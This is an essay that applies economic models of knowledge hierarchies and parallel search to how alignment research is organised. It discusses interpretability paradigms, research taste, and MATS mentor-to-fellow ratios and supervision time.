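The unsolved problems in this model are easier than true open problems, because anyone who sees them can learn to solve them by the next period. The model is still useful for thinking about research, since expertise in it takes time to build and can lose its value.

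Each new layer of experts adds less output than the one before. In the earlier example, the first layer raises net output per person from 0.67 to 0.77, and all further layers together raise it only to 0.78. People can invest in a better technology while still using the old one. When they switch, everything the experts knew about the old technology becomes worthless, and everyone works alone again.

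In one of Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's numerical examples, people switch to a new technology every 21 periods. After each switch, incomes fall at first and then rise above their old level. People improve the next technology slowly early in each cycle, because the returns are a long way off. The rate of improvement grows by nearly 15% per period as the next switch approaches.

### Why easier communication can slow innovation

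Shorter calls make a mature organisation more productive, but they don't help people who have just adopted a new technology and have no expert to call. The table applies this to the earlier example, and its last column shows how much better a new technology must be to match the mature organisation immediately.

| | Net output per person, no experts yet | Net output per person, mature organisation | Improvement needed |
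|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.67 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Calls half as long | 0.67 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Learning half as costly | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7% |

The old technology becomes harder to leave if calls take half as long, but easier to leave if learning takes half the effort, because people who learn easily lose less when they have no experts.

People may switch before the new technology is this much better, because they know it will get its own experts. Shorter calls make those future experts more valuable too. So whether shorter calls speed up or slow down innovation depends on how much people care about later income. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's simulations, cutting h from 0.9 to 0.7 raises long-run growth if people value next period's income at 90% of this period's, but lowers growth if they value it at 87%. Inventors who can't sell their inventions for full value behave like impatient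 ones.

If people value the future slightly less than this, growth can stop at the intermediate communication costs mentioned earlier. When calls are very short, the first few layers provide nearly all the benefit, so people build those and then switch to a new technology. When calls are somewhat longer, many layers are each worth adding, so people keep postponing the switch. They never expect to use a new technology, so they don't invest in one. Their descendants inherit a large organisation and an undeveloped alternative that would take too long to improve.

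Something similar could happen in a research field, where newcomers who join an established approach have many experts to ask and those who try a new one have none. Making experts easier to reach might therefore draw people towards the established approach, even if it has few discoveries left. This is an inference from a model of economic growth, not a finding about researchers.

### Where new technologies come from

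The conclusion about communication depends on an assumption that changed between drafts. An August draft of *Organizing Growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2007) treated radical innovation as a by-product of expertise. The more the top layer of experts learned about the current technology, the better the next one would be. Under that assumption, shorter calls always speed up growth, because experts who can take more calls have reason to study rarer problems.

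In an example from that draft, when a call takes almost an hour (h = 0.99), people adopt a new technology every period, and growth is about 2.2% per period. When h is 0.8, they build ten layers before switching, and growth is 3.2%. When h is 0.6, they build 26 layers, and growth is 4.8%. In this version, large organisations that keep the same technology for a long time are therefore good for innovation.

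By December, the two economists had made innovation in their model a deliberate investment, which people can neglect while they exploit what they already have. The published version, *Organizing growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2012), also concludes that better communication can reduce or stop growth. Their later survey describes innovation in the published model as a costly investment too.

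The main question is whether solving the remaining problems of one approach produces the ideas for the next. If it does, better access to experts should help with both kinds of work. Otherwise, they compete for the same people.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite Rebecca Henderson's study of the machines that print circuit patterns onto computer chips. Between 1962 and 1986 the industry went through five generations of these machines, and a different firm led each one. Cobilt led the first with 44% of sales, Canon the second with 67%, Perkin-Elmer the third with 78%, GCA the fourth with 55% and Nikon the fifth with 70%. Expertise in one generation evidently did not secure the lead in the next. This fits both versions of the model, because experts' knowledge becomes obsolete in both. Market shares can't show whether the new leaders' ideas came from work on the previous generation.

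### Searching in parallel

Extra juniors with the same knowledge don't help with ordinary exceptions, but if a problem is open and ten juniors try ten different approaches, one may succeed. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 40% with ten juniors and 95% with sixty.

This also changes what limits the number of juniors an expert can support. In the extension above, she searched for answers herself, so she could support few juniors when answers took long to find. If the juniors do the searching, the limit is the time she spends suggesting approaches and judging results. At six minutes an hour per junior, she can support ten, even if each approach takes months to try.

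Trying everything at once can be wasteful, because the first success makes the other attempts unnecessary. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the cheapest schedule for reaching a 95% chance of success within six periods when each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. The schedule starts with 6 attempts in the first period and, as long as every attempt fails, continues with 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that follow. This can take as many as 60 attempts but averages only about 23.

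Sometimes, though, trying two approaches at once is faster and cheaper than trying one. The economist Richard Nelson showed this with an example about fighter aircraft. Building a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The table compares the average cost and time of four plans, including one that Scherer added, in which the air force builds a second or third prototype only if the earlier ones disappoint.

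| Plan | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype is worth its cost because it reduces the air force's risk of being stuck with a bad design. Building prototypes one after another costs even less than building them in parallel, but takes longer. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, favoured parallel development when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system.

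Scherer finds that more approaches are worth trying when a solution is more valuable and when each approach is less likely to work, provided the search is worthwhile at all. Researchers have more reason to try approaches one at a time if they can learn from failures, since later attempts will have better odds. Being able to learn from each other while they work gives them more reason to try approaches at the same time.

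### What an expert can add to a search

If ten juniors each try an approach with a 5% chance of working, the team has a 40% chance of success. Adding an eleventh junior would raise that to 43%. For an expert to help as much as the eleventh junior, she must raise each approach's chance of working to at least 5.5%. If she raises it to 10%, the team's chance becomes 65%.

An experienced researcher may be able to help without knowing the answer. She may remember which approaches failed and why, or recognise early that a result is probably a mistake. People often call this kind of judgement research taste.

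*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of it, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. It compares AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, using the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. There were 24 experts, with at least two per task. A separate AI agent writes the code for the model under test, so the model's own coding ability doesn't affect the result. By the paper's definition, a researcher who matches the expert's score with half as much computing for experiments has twice the taste.

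If good judgement can halve the number of experiments a team needs, it is worth as much as doubling the number of juniors. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems in advance and scored the results, so their benchmark does not measure the ability to choose a problem, or to recognise progress when researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that experts can pick the best approach early. American authorities initially supported five methods of producing the material for it. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods' apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the centrifuge seemed one of the best. Less than a year later, the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable, and they continued with the other four. The centrifuge later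 became the preferred method of poorer countries.

An expert who chooses every approach may also lead the whole team into the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her direction is wrong and nothing will work. If it is right, each approach has a 20% chance of working. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the team's chance of success falls from 65% to 45%. Eleven people who chose independently, with only a 5% chance each, would do almost as well. Scherer makes a similar point about organisations that run many projects but favour one broad technical approach.

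### Flat and hierarchical research teams

Studies of scientific papers give some evidence on whether hierarchy suits open problems. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, measured how hierarchical a team was by the share of its members who played leading roles. They estimated this share for about 16.4 million papers, because most papers don't state their authors' roles. The work of hierarchical teams was less novel and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited more in the short term but had less influence in the long term. People at the top of these teams published more than they would in flat teams, and people below them published less.

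To test whether the result only reflected inventive people preferring flat teams, Xu and colleagues compared the same person in different teams of the same size. They found that the person's work was more likely to be disruptive in a flat team. This rules out fixed differences between people as the explanation, but the same scientist might gather a few equals to explore a strange idea and use a hierarchical team to develop a proven one. Hierarchical teams would then produce less novel work because people give them the kind of problems that, in Garicano's theory, hierarchies are good at solving.

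The result also depends on who counts as a leader. *Not Just Large* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that counted mainly the people who conceived and designed the research as leaders. By that measure, flatter teams seemed to produce less disruptive work, not more. Teams working on an open problem might therefore do better if a few people choose the direction, even if many others share the rest of the leadership.

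## Which problems in alignment research are exceptions

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than today's. Some of it consists of experiments on existing AI models, and some is close to pure mathematics. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic says it aims to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control, and that a central challenge is finding concrete technical work that people can do today to prevent them. Alignment researchers first have to decide which problems to work on, unlike doctors on a hospital ward, whose patients arrive whether or not the doctors know what to do.

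### Research before and after a paradigm

Kuhn's best-known example of a young science is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he says there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and put off studying conduction. Others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Each writer on optics before Newton also felt he had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and many of their books were arguments with rival schools.

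People who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, which won over most of his rivals, although his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged objects repel each other. Researchers stopped arguing about fundamentals, agreed on which experiments were worth doing, and built special equipment to do them in much more detail.

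Kuhn called an achievement like Franklin's a *paradigm*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives researchers new puzzles, ways to approach them, and a standard for judging solutions. A knowledge hierarchy needs something similar. Before Franklin, electricians had no agreed set of common problems that a junior should learn to solve first, and a junior who asked two experts the same question might get two incompatible answers.

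A paradigm does not supply the answers, though. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, another chapter of the book, Kuhn says that a problem is a puzzle only if people can assume it has a solution and have rules for what would count as one. A jigsaw made of random pieces from two different boxes may have no solution. A child who arranges the pieces of an ordinary jigsaw into a pretty pattern has not solved it, because the pieces have to interlock and leave no holes.

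Most puzzles in normal science are still open problems, since nobody has solved them before. So even in a mature research field, unlike on a hospital ward, juniors meet many questions that no senior colleague can answer, though they and their colleagues would recognise an answer if they saw one.

### Is alignment preparadigmatic?

John Wentworth, who studies how minds form abstractions, wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that he had hoped the field would become paradigmatic and make much faster progress, and that this hope was "basically dead". A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he described the search for his next theoretical step as "wide open, very exploratory". Dovetail similarly thinks agent foundations has not matured, and says this is why many of its research problems consist of clearing up confusion or finding definitions.

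Lee Sharkey disagrees about one part of alignment research, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the internal parts of an AI model produce its outputs. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that this subfield took almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and older research on neural networks. For example, interpretability researchers switch off parts of a network to find out what they do, as neuroscientists do with parts of a brain.

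Sharkey divides the subfield's history into two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied single neurons. From 2022 they studied patterns of activity across many neurons, which they found with a method called sparse dictionary learning. By mid-2025 he thought this second wave was in crisis, because too many results did not fit its assumptions.

Much of the argument that followed was about the word "preparadigmatic". Adam Shai suggested in a comment that people who call interpretability preparadigmatic may only mean that it lacks a good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, wanted a term for that situation because it affects how people should do research. Sharkey accepted that whether the word applies depends on one's point of view, and that interpretability could reasonably count as preparadigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning.

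A more useful question is which parts of alignment research have agreed standards. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith says that much of the experimental work looks like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. People can evaluate the conceptual work only by "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith notes that they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement this way, for instance in philosophy.

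*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* also argues that AI safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields. But it acknowledges that AI safety research may be harder to judge because nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligent system. Experiments can show that a method works on today's models, but researchers can only argue about its value for later ones.

### Three kinds of difficulty

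Garicano's theory applies very differently depending on why a junior alignment researcher is stuck. The mentor may know the answer. Perhaps nobody knows it, but the mentor is better at judging which approaches could work. Or researchers may not agree on what an answer would look like.

**Known answers.** If the mentor knows the answer, the basic model applies. The junior can learn more, or the organisation can provide more expert time. Sometimes the person who knows the answer works in another field. Interpretability researchers noticed by 2016 that single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, and for years they were unsure what to do about it. According to Sharkey, neuroscientists had noticed the same thing in brains perhaps as early as 1998. They had also known about sparse dictionary learning since the 1990s, while interpretability researchers took it up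 in 2022. So part of what looked like an open problem was an ordinary exception that had not reached the right expert. Sharkey thinks knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount.

**Open problems with an agreed test.** Early sparse dictionaries underestimated the strength of the patterns they found, a fault called shrinkage. At first nobody knew how to fix this, but researchers could measure whether a fix worked, and several groups tried different ones. This is the parallel search described earlier, in which a mentor helps by steering juniors away from approaches that are unlikely to work.

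Some questions in alignment research have no agreed test for an answer. Interpretability researchers say that networks represent "features", but they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Wentworth thinks one could reasonably call his group's recent mathematics the only rigorous foothold on the core problem of abstraction, but a reader who had studied the same subject replied that it did not look like much progress. If people can't agree on whether a problem has been solved, no one can calculate F(z), the share of problems that a person can solve.

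A mentor can still spend an hour on such a question, so mentors' time still limits the number of juniors. But we can't tell from the theory whether the hour was worth spending. Adding mentors may only add opinions, and the organisation has the difficulty of choosing the experts, which Hayek set aside. It also can't pay mentors according to whether their advice worked, and Fuchs and colleagues found that a market for advice needs such payments.

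A question can change from one kind to another. If researchers agree on a definition, the question becomes an open problem with a test, and once somebody solves it, juniors can ask for the answer. Dovetail is trying to make the first of these changes by searching for definitions.

### One project, from question to interpretation

Sharkey's own work on *parameter decomposition* includes all three kinds of difficulty. A network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If θ is the list of all of them, the method writes it as a sum of components,

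θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ,

in which each component should do one job. A network may have learned that the sky is blue, for example. If one component stores this fact, researchers should be able to remove that component without changing the network's answer to a question about something else.

*Choosing the question.* The project grew out of results that sparse dictionaries could not explain. A small dictionary leaves out some features, but a larger one may split a single feature into several, so it is unclear which dictionary shows the real features. Attempts to use dictionaries for practical tasks also gave mixed results. But Sharkey acknowledges that other researchers are still making real progress with them, and there was no agreed test for whether it was time to try something else.

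Splitting a network's parameters into components is a design problem, because there are infinitely many ways to do it. Even a network with two parameters, (3, 5), could be split into (3, 0) + (0, 5) or (1, 4) + (2, 1). The researchers therefore had to decide what makes one split better than another. They required the components to add up to the original parameters. They also wanted each component to be as simple as possible, and as few components as possible to be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on its training data.

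These requirements made a vague question precise enough for a computer to work on, but there was no agreed way to test the requirements themselves. One commenter asked why a short description should be the goal. Another pointed out that many jobs might need the same parameters at full strength, in which case the method could return the original network as a single component.

Sharkey says little about the coding stage. An experienced colleague has probably met many of the coding problems in a project like this before, such as code that runs out of memory. But some are very hard. In a comment on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team's work on sparse dictionaries in a large model would have been impossible without research engineers. The expert on such problems may be an engineer who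 would not claim to know which research question to ask.

In June 2025, Sharkey wrote that the method was not yet robust enough, and did not work on large enough networks, to show that it solved the problems of sparse dictionaries in practice. This open problem had a fairly clear test, since researchers can see whether a method works on a larger network.

*Interpretation.* Researchers were already splitting up a network's activity, and Shai doubted that splitting up its parameters was so different. Another commenter noted that even if the components add up correctly, one of them may be a large remainder that nobody can explain. Sharkey agreed that a third wave would need a new consensus as well as better experiments, so there was again no agreed test at this stage.

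Nobody appears to have counted the problems in such a project, so the figures in the next table are invented to illustrate how the problems might be distributed.

| Stage | Main difficulty | Problems | Exceptions | Mentor time per exception | Total mentor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No agreed test | 2 | 2 | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Design | No agreed test, then open problems | 8 | 6 | 1 hour | 6 hours |
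| Coding | Known answers | 50 | 10 | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Running | Known answers and open problems | 30 | 6 | 15 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Interpretation | Open problems and no agreed test | 10 | 6 | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Whole project | | 100 | 30 | | 22 hours |

The illustrative exception rate is 30%, and more than half of the exceptions come from coding and running. But those exceptions take up only 4 of the mentor's 22 hours. If better training halved the number of exceptions at both stages, the exception rate would fall to 22%, and the mentor would save 2 hours.

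In Garicano's basic model, every referral takes the same amount of time, so the exception rate is enough to calculate how much help juniors need. For research, one would also need to know which problems were the exceptions.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

An *agenda* is a line of research with a chosen problem and a general approach to it. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, distinguishes three types of people by what they contribute to an agenda. According to a report by yams and colleagues, *Iterators* are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use them to decide what to try next. *Connectors* link theory with experiments and come up with new agendas. *Amplifiers* understand the research well enough to contribute to it, but are most useful as managers and communicators. The report's main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, and Paul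 Christiano is one of its several examples of Connectors.

These types are not layers of a hierarchy. Experienced Iterators often have good judgement about what to try and may lead teams, while many applicants to MATS are inexperienced Connectors. Few people fit one type perfectly, and the differences tend to shrink with experience.

According to yams and colleagues, even inexperienced Iterators can help a team that has many experiments to run, but inexperienced Connectors tend not to contribute much. The three kinds of difficulty may explain this. A new Iterator can start with coding problems that somebody nearby knows how to solve, whereas a new Connector starts with questions that have no agreed test and may have no easy problems to practise on.

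Amplifiers have no obvious counterpart in Garicano's model, where the only way to help juniors is to answer their questions. MATS employs research managers in this role. They guide and coordinate its researchers, and tell people whom to ask about a particular problem. These referrals can save experts time, as labels do in Carmona and Laohakunakorn's model, even if the manager couldn't solve the problem herself. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit for people who want to expand the field.

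In a later update based on interviews in late 2025, MATS described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It defined taste as the ability to find promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

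### Does an agenda make problems more predictable?

The essay *Disagreements about alignment* distinguishes "rowing" (work within an agenda) from "steering", which includes trying to agree on whether an agenda would help with alignment if it succeeded. If an agenda makes problems more predictable, juniors should be able to do more rowing alone, even while experts disagree about steering.

Some of the evidence fits this. Yams and colleagues report that safety teams at the largest AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted Iterators to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas and had little use for a second. Funders preferred proposals within a few existing directions to many new agendas.

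If the agenda settles the question in advance and halves the number of exceptions in design and interpretation, the exception rate in the illustrative project falls from 30% to 22%, as it did with better training in coding and running. But the agenda saves the mentor twelve hours, compared with two for the training.

However, an agenda can't remove every difficult problem. The companies' backlog also included questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. Within an agenda, people reuse methods and tools, so a junior who has trained one sparse dictionary can train another without help, but may be just as puzzled by what the second one shows.

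The gain also depends on how long the agenda lasts. The learning cost, c, is the effort of study divided by the time the knowledge stays useful. If an agenda doubles predictability, λ, but people abandon it in half the time, c doubles as well. The ratio λ/c then stays the same, and so does the best number of juniors per expert. This could matter in interpretability, where Sharkey's second wave reached its crisis only about three years after it started.

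Finally, a research agenda makes problems more predictable partly by excluding the less predictable ones. A hospital ward that admitted only patients with one of three common conditions would have a very low exception rate, but it would not help the patients it turned away.

### When the routine problems are the wrong ones

Wentworth begins his criticism of the field with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers may likewise choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not these are the ones that matter. Kuhn thought this was a general risk. He wrote that a paradigm can cut scientists off from socially important problems that they can't state in its terms. He also wrote that normal science seems to advance so quickly partly because scientists choose puzzles they ought to be able to solve.

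In interpretability, this objection has become a dispute about how to measure success. Some researchers want to judge methods by whether they help with practical safety tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this would favor whatever methods perform best on those tasks over work aimed at understanding how a model functions.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much relevance an organisation should give up for predictability. With eighteen-minute calls, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased net output from 0.68 to 0.78 per person. Suppose that problems inside an agenda have the higher λ but their solutions are worth less. By the same formulas, the agenda loses its advantage if each of its solutions is worth less than about 89% of a solution to a problem outside it. A fairly small loss of relevance can therefore cancel a large gain in predictability. But this assumes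 that somebody can solve the problems outside the agenda. If those problems have no agreed test, an agenda of doubtful relevance may still be the better choice.

Working on the wrong agenda can also help researchers find a better one. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". Interpretability gives some support for this. Many researchers were using the same method and could compare results, which is how they learned that features split in larger dictionaries. If each had started from different foundations, they might have taken longer to notice that anything was wrong.

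Researchers found those faults in networks they already had. Anthropic's alignment team expects its work to matter most in a world that AI has already transformed, where the systems may be very different from today's. An agenda could pass every test on current models and then fail on the first system dangerous enough to matter. Until then, junior researchers working on it might find few problems to refer to senior colleagues, like the residents who did not notice their own mistakes.

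## Supervision time in alignment organisations and fellowships

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about the people AI safety organisations need and struggle to find. Their organisations included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews concerned technical research, and fewer covered policy and governance.

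The main finding was that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Many talented juniors want to join, but each senior researcher can take on only a few before mentoring quality falls, even when there is money to hire more. So organisations look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own direction. The theory predicts this preference, since able juniors use less of an expert's time.

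MATS describes its results as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and gives no figures for the time supervisors spend with each junior. Not every organisation had the same difficulty. Some of the larger ones had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

### How organisations choose juniors

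The interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. They learned less from interviews, credentials and even publications. This is partly why fellowships are useful to them. A MATS fellowship is a funded placement of ten to twelve weeks. By the end, the mentor has watched the junior, or *fellow*, at work and can describe that work to employers.

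Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could screen four or five times as many people. If an expert spends one hour a week on each person, a trial takes four hours and a twelve-week fellowship takes 12. Replacing each fellowship with four or five trials would therefore use more expert time overall, 16 to 20 hours instead of 12.

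Fellowships have become very selective. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reports that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent writing about hiring in the field, puts the acceptance rate at many fellowships below 3%, but projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026.

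These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people can apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five fellowships has a 14% chance of at least one offer.

Selective programmes may also be turning away people who would have done well. In three MATS cohorts, the information in fellows' applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but were unrelated to mentors' ratings. This may be partly because mentors rated only people who had got in, whose test scores probably varied less than those of all applicants.

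It is also unclear whether greater selectivity has produced better fellows. Kidd says measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, have consistently increased, but in the unsigned analysis, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts.

### How many fellows could one mentor support?

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) offers its fellows one to two hours of mentoring a week. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour, plus messages between meetings. At the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group that takes MATS fellows, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme, several mentors planned one weekly meeting of thirty to sixty minutes.

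The span of control that these hours imply is a new calculation, not a published figure. If a mentor has H hours a week for mentoring and each fellow takes m of them, the number of fellows she can support is

n = H / m.

This is the earlier span formula in a form that needs less information. MATS fellows work forty hours a week, so for a full-time mentor, h × [1 − F(z)] equals m/40. The span depends only on this product, so we can calculate it from meeting times without knowing how often a fellow gets stuck or how long each question takes.

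| Mentor time per fellow per week | Fellows per full-time mentor | Fellows per mentor with four hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 80 | 8 |
| One hour | 40 | 4 |
| Two hours | 20 | 2 |
| Three hours | 13 | 1.3 |

The actual numbers are much closer to the last column. The next table draws on Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS's account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25, and the MATS programme pages *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

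| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

These ratios understate how many people some mentors advise. Mentors at Anthropic and several other organisations often share projects, so a fellow may have two or three mentors. Fellows also tend to be in larger groups than the average suggests, because mentors with more fellows account for a larger share of all fellows. In winter 2024–25 there were two fellows per mentor, but the median fellow had a mentor with three fellows.

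Managers at AI companies supervise many more people. In January 2026, Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A manager who spent all their time supervising 18 people could give each about two hours a week, close to the table's figure for a full-time mentor. But these employees have passed a demanding selection process and may need less help than fellows. Kidd added that such teams ask whether a new hire is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether the person could soon manage others.

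### Why mentors take so few fellows

Experts in Garicano's basic model spend all their time helping, while most mentors also do their own research. A mentor who meets two fellows for an hour each spends only 5% of a forty-hour week with them. Raising that to 20% would let her support eight fellows, but she would lose six more hours of her own research every week.

Mentors also spend time on fellows outside meetings. They may read drafts, answer messages and think about the project, and they may have helped to choose the fellows. As a made-up example, suppose a mentor spends twenty hours reading applications and interviewing people, then takes two fellows for ten weeks. Selection alone adds an hour per fellow per week, as much as the meetings. A fixed amount of time like this adds more per week in a short fellowship than in a job that lasts for years.

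Money limits the size of programmes too. MATS now offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone could cost up to $5.2 million. Computing doesn't seem to limit fellows, though. When the budget was $12,000 each, Kidd said most fellows spent far less and basically nobody ran short.

A programme that provides desks and housing must also set an approximate cohort size before it knows how good the applicants will be. For winter 2024–25, MATS planned for 80 fellows and chose its mentors partly to fit that number.

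### Is there really a shortage of mentors?

For that cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, nearly three times as many as MATS had room for. For summer 2025, 115 people applied and 57 became mentors. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 100% of prospective mentors in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. A shortage of willing mentors is therefore unlikely to be what limits the programme.

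There is no clear sign that mentors are becoming scarcer relative to fellows. Kidd says mentor applications are growing about 1.5 times a year. For fellows, he gave a range of 1.4 to 1.7 times on the podcast, and he wrote in his essay that their applications were growing faster than mentors'. Both are growing faster than the field, which he estimates is growing about 25% a year. At these rates, mentor applications would more than triple in three years, while the number of people in the field would about double.

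However, not everyone who is willing to mentor would be good at it. MATS asked twelve experienced people in the field to rate those who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25. It generally accepted applicants who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to cover more research areas. It took 7 of the 24 applicants who worked on interpretability, compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control. So there may be spare mentors in one area and too few in another.

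Mentors may also ask for more fellows than they will take. Some accepted fewer than MATS offered them. MATS then offered places to other mentors and drew on its waiting list, but still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. Mentors were therefore probably ready to supervise fewer than 223 fellows.

Experts don't agree on who the good mentors are, either, so how short the field is of experts depends on whom one counts. One commenter on Kidd's essay accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replacing them with people working on easy but useless ones. Kidd can point to his panel of advisers, but that won't persuade a critic who thinks most of the field they come from has the wrong priorities.

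*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, based on figures that were unpublished when the review appeared. It also suggests that some governance programmes may struggle to find applicants who meet their basic requirements. Empty places could mean that juniors are the scarce group, but they could also result from a shortage of expert time, if mentors reject anyone who would need more than an hour a week.

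Much of the conflict disappears if we treat mentoring a fellow and supervising an employee as separate commitments. At an hour a week, a ten-week fellowship takes ten hours of a mentor's time. An employee who needs the same weekly help takes about 48 hours every year and also needs a salary. The table applies these figures to the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to complete fellowships in 2026, assuming an expert works 1,920 hours a year.

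| | Expert hours | Full-time experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-week fellowships | 20,000–25,000 | 10–13 |
| First year of employment, if all get jobs | 96,000–120,000 | 50–63 |

The next year's fellows would need the same amount of supervision, on top of what those already employed need. Researchers could therefore be eager to mentor for a summer while organisations still lack supervisors for permanent staff. This is an inference from rough figures, but it fits the mentor applications and the interviews. It suggests that adding fellowship places would do little good unless organisations can supervise more of the people who finish.

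### Reducing the help each junior needs

Research managers are the remedy with the most direct evidence. At MATS, they tell fellows whom to ask, help with stalled projects and give feedback on research plans. Fellows can then bring their mentors fewer and clearer questions, which lowers the helping cost, h.

After the winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor told MATS that research management had helped them accomplish 10% more, had given them four more productive hours, and was worth $3,000 to them. A mentor who meets each of three fellows for an hour a week spends thirty hours with them over ten weeks, or ten hours per fellow. If the four hours are a total for the programme, they cover less than half the time needed to meet another fellow. The survey figures are mentors' own estimates, and there was no comparison group of mentors without a research manager.

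In Garicano's model, when help becomes easier to get, an organisation mainly responds by using less-trained juniors. A fellowship with good research managers might therefore accept people who would otherwise have needed too much of a mentor's time, rather than give each mentor more fellows. That would be valuable in a field that turns away so many applicants. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest senior people to find, although they need not be great researchers themselves. CBAI planned to have two for up to fifteen fellows.

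A written agenda also lowers h, because a mentor can explain the background once instead of to each fellow separately. In group meetings, a mentor can likewise answer shared questions once. In MATS's summer 2026 programme, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy planned to meet his fellows together for an hour a week. A mentor in agent foundations planned an hour with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting every week. With three fellows, that would take five scheduled hours a week, compared with one under Conmy's plan. There seems to be no evidence on how much fellows lose by sharing a meeting, and it probably depends on how similar their projects are.

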